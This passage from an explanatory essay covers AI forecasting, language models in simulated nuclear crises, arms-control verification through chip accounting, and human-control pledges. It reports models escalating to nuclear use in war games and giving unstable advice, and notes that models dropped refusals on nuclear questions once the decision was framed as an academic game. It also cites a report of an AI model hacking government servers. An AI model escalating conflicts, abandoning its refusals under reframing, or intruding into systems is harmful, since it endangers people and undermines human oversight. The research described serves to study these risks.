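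Fearon's bargaining model supports her point. In the earlier example of a war with small losses, A put its chance of winning at 70%, B put A's chance at 40%, and a settlement required the two estimates to differ by no more than 20 points. Suppose a shared simulation puts A's chance at 50% and each government moves a third of the way towards that figure. A's estimate falls to about 63% and B's rises to about 43%, which narrows the gap to the required 20 points. The gap would shrink by the same amount if the simulation's figure were 20% or 80%. A shared forecast could therefore help to keep the peace even if it was wrong, as long as both sides gave it the same weight.

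A government with a secret weapon would give a shared simulation less weight, because it would leave the weapon out, know that the result understated its strength, and rely on its own estimate instead. Kreps admits that shared systems could spread one false assumption to every government that used them. Even an accurate simulation could do harm if it showed one side that it would soon be much weaker, which would expose the commitment problem.

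Shared simulations would also have to be accurate to warn leaders of real dangers. Fearon doubts that AGI could predict whether the United States and China will fight in 2028, or whether such a war would become nuclear. The answer depends on a vast number of small events that nobody can observe, and the number grows with each day the forecast extends. He compares the task to predicting next week's lottery numbers, or whether it will rain in Beijing on a given day many months away.

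An AGI could estimate the probability of a great-power war, but such wars are too rare for anyone to tell whether the estimate was accurate. Suppose one system puts the chance of war at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%, and both seem equally credible at first. Ten years of peace would favour the first system by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. Odds of 10 to 1 would take about 113 years of peace.

Forecasts look more useful for smaller, short-term questions, such as whether a rival will move a fleet within the month. A government could check these forecasts against what happened and learn how far to trust the system before having to rely on it. But a good record on fleet movements would not prove that the system could predict a leader's decision about whether to go to war. The KGB's computer model may have measured Soviet strength fairly well, but it revealed nothing about American intentions.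 Karl Mueller also points out that major wars have usually involved poor decisions by clever leaders with reasonably good information, and he doubts that AI will change this.

### Frontier models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models have often escalated when researchers put them in charge of countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. According to a summary of the results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and a few arms races ended in nuclear use.

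In a more detailed experiment, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further by accident, and the opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate choice. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

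In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it crossed each threshold.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
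| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them.

GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. With one, its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17% of games to all of them, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. In one game, Claude was close to victory a turn before the deadline and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking, because it had not followed through on a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Governments can make the same mistake when they take a rival's past restraint for weakness.

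The rules of the game explain part of the escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. So a model that used nuclear weapons first would usually gain territory, and one that made concessions would usually lose it. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they came with. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes another game in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states, and argues that nobody yet knows the source of AI escalation.

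Jensen and colleagues removed the incentive to score points and asked eight American and Chinese models for advice on 151 scenarios. Half were crises in which the model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The models chose a nuclear option between 8% and 23% of the time. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended a nuclear attack more than 1.9% of the time.

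That seems far more restrained than Payne's results, but small chances add up over a long crisis. A model with a 1.9% chance of choosing a nuclear attack in each turn would do so at least once in about a quarter of games as long as Payne's average.

The models' advice was also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about a crisis five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine models tested took part once the researchers presented the decision as a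 move in an academic game.

A president could therefore get different advice from the same model if staff rephrased the question. Jensen and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat each question, shuffle the options and change the countries involved. Advisers could do the same, and disregard the advice of a model that kept changing its answer.

### What the games show about real leaders

Human experts have played similar games, which allows a comparison with the models' behaviour. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas) records a game, run from August 2023 to November 2024, about a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. Players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool as the crisis developed. The Hoover Institution's (2023) slides for players set the crisis in 2026.

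Researchers compared 107 human experts with language models and found considerable agreement but also significant differences. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario. But the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* reports that in another simulated conflict over Taiwan, the people repeatedly escalated, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

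These results are better evidence of how easily a model's advice changes than of how often a president would follow it. They do not support a general claim that AI is more warlike than people. The human players knew that nobody would die, so even their choices are an uncertain guide to what real leaders would do.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders will not hand nuclear decisions to a machine, because they usually trust their own judgement and voters would punish any leader who proposed it. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese army found none for nuclear decision-making.

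This argument is convincing for the final order to launch, but a model could influence a crisis much earlier. Jensen and colleagues note that models may shape the assessments and options that reach a leader. Suppose a staff officer asks a model for five possible responses to an attack. If the model treats a small nuclear strike as manageable, it may include such a strike in the list.

Payne's models treated all-out war as very different from a limited nuclear attack, whereas governments have avoided using any nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Governments may soon have more options for limited nuclear attacks. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with tactical weapons that they regard as "more usable" in regional wars.

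AI can also mislead leaders who never ask it for advice. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to and spread AI-generated images online, according to AI Frontiers. In a crisis, a forged video of an attack could do more harm than a bad recommendation, because a leader would think she had seen the evidence.

### Checking whether a rival keeps an agreement

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help governments monitor arms control agreements and make promises that they could not later break. That would ease the commitment problem. For example, an AI inspector might search a laboratory's records and report only whether the laboratory had broken a rule, without revealing its secrets. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and Rendall and colleagues warn that adversaries can manipulate today's AI systems.

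Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, doubt that inspections of AI models can work. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's other weapons. To find out what an AI model is for, they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. That access would also show an enemy where to attack.

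Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise too. A warship needs cabins for its crew, but a crewless cargo ship fitted with missile launchers could look like any other cargo ship. An army might also convert civilian drones for war within hours by retraining their software.

Governments can sometimes keep the difference visible. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in underground silos so they could survive an attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two much easier to tell apart, though neither country did it to help inspectors.

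The cartel of leading states and companies that Vaynman and Volpe propose would do something similar on purpose. Members could use watermarks and separate hardware, require military AI to show how it reached its decisions, and audit one another's systems. Countries outside the cartel would have to accept its standards to buy advanced military AI, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from countries that buy nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe do not think the United States could enforce such rules alone, because AI spreads too easily. A deal between two governments would leave out companies and other countries that also matter.

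The cartel would be better at identifying honest armies than at catching dishonest ones, because a watermark shows that a system is military, but an unmarked system may be military too. A government planning a surprise attack could use ordinary commercial models, which already do sensitive work. In 2024, Anthropic announced that it had put Claude in a top-secret system to help an American nuclear agency assess risks. The proposal also assumes that the leading powers will reach each stage of AI at about the same time, so a country that expected to pull far ahead would have less reason to join.

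Miles Brundage is more hopeful about inspections because he would begin with chips. Each chip can do only so many calculations a second, and a few companies supply most of the advanced ones. Inspectors who knew how many chips a country had could therefore work out the maximum amount of computing it could have done. The country would explain how it had used the chips, and inspectors would try to reduce the amount of unexplained computing, which Brundage calls "dark compute", to an acceptable level.

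How much computing inspectors can leave unaccounted for depends on how much a secret project needs. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips, and training a frontier model takes 100,000 of them for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. The country has 365 million chip-days a year. If it cannot account for 5% of them, it could have secretly trained one such model and most of a second. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for more than 97% of the country's computing. If better algorithms halved the computing needed every year, that share would rise to more than 99.6% after three years.

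Real inspectors would at first fall far short of that standard, because published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15 and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Brundage recognises that a data centre's owner may not control its chips, and that outward signs will probably not show whether anyone is using them for military purposes. He hopes special hardware could prove that a model still had certain properties without revealing the model, and that AI could speed up the research needed for inspections.

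Countries that followed the rules would keep their access to new chips, while those that broke them might face trade sanctions or have their chips switched off remotely. Other states would threaten force only in extreme cases. Brundage distinguishes this from an ordinary preventive attack because the offender would have broken standards that everyone knew in advance. But China may be unwilling to rely on chips that Washington could help to switch off, especially after the American restrictions of November 2026.

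Brundage and his fellow contributors want to verify partly different things. He wants to know how much advanced AI a country could be developing and whether it is safe, while Vaynman and Volpe want to know whether a system is for war. Accounting for chips could help answer his question even if theirs proves impossible to answer. It would also reduce mistakes about a rival's strength. Showing that a rival could have only a little hidden computing power would reassure a government that feared a secret breakthrough, while finding a large unexplained amount would warn one that thought its rival was far behind. Chip accounting would not reveal that a rival had stolen a finished model, because copying one takes very little computing power.

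Brundage also suggests smaller steps, including joint safety research, laboratory visits and advance notice of major new models. Through these, officials and researchers on both sides would know whom to call when something alarmed them, though the steps would not prove that a country had no secret project.

### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

Every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements:

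| Country | Statement | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | A person "in the loop" for informing and carrying out the president's decisions |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report to the same treaty conference, 2026 | A decisive role for human involvement and judgement |
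| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions |
| India | Speech in Geneva, February 2026 | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment on a UN resolution | Support for meaningful human control |

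The American and French promises cover both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the information that leaders receive. The joint statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision, so a country could honor it while AI did most of the work of detecting an attack and proposing a response. AI is already starting to enter command and early-warning systems, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*.

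The countries also have no agreed definitions. In American usage, a person "in the loop" must select the target and authorise the attack, whereas a person "on the loop" can stop an automated attack but need not approve it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that the lack of shared definitions and clear national positions still hinders governments.

Even a human in the loop may depend on a machine's judgement. Suppose an AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm has only a 9% chance of being real. In a crisis that raises the daily chance of attack to one in 1,000, the same alarm has a 91% chance of being real. To interpret the alarm, the officer on duty needs an estimate of the current chance of attack, which may come from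 an AI forecast of the rival's intentions that nobody has been able to test.

Leaders may also have little time. They have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond, but AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles could cut this to less than ten. People under such pressure tend to fix on the first idea they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous proposals came in the first days, and American leaders had time to reject them.

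For reasons like these, the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". A government could also keep warning systems separate from the systems that recommend a response, and require evidence from a second source that does not use the same AI.

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. Xi's state visit to Washington that September gave the United States and China a chance to agree on limits. After the visit, the Straits Times opinion article *US v China* (2026) argued that the world still needed meaningful safeguards. It cited the news, which broke on the second day of the visit, that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers.

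Agreeing on what "human control" means would be a modest first step, since neither country would have to open a laboratory or reveal a weapon. Russia might be harder to include. It supports human control in general but opposes writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.
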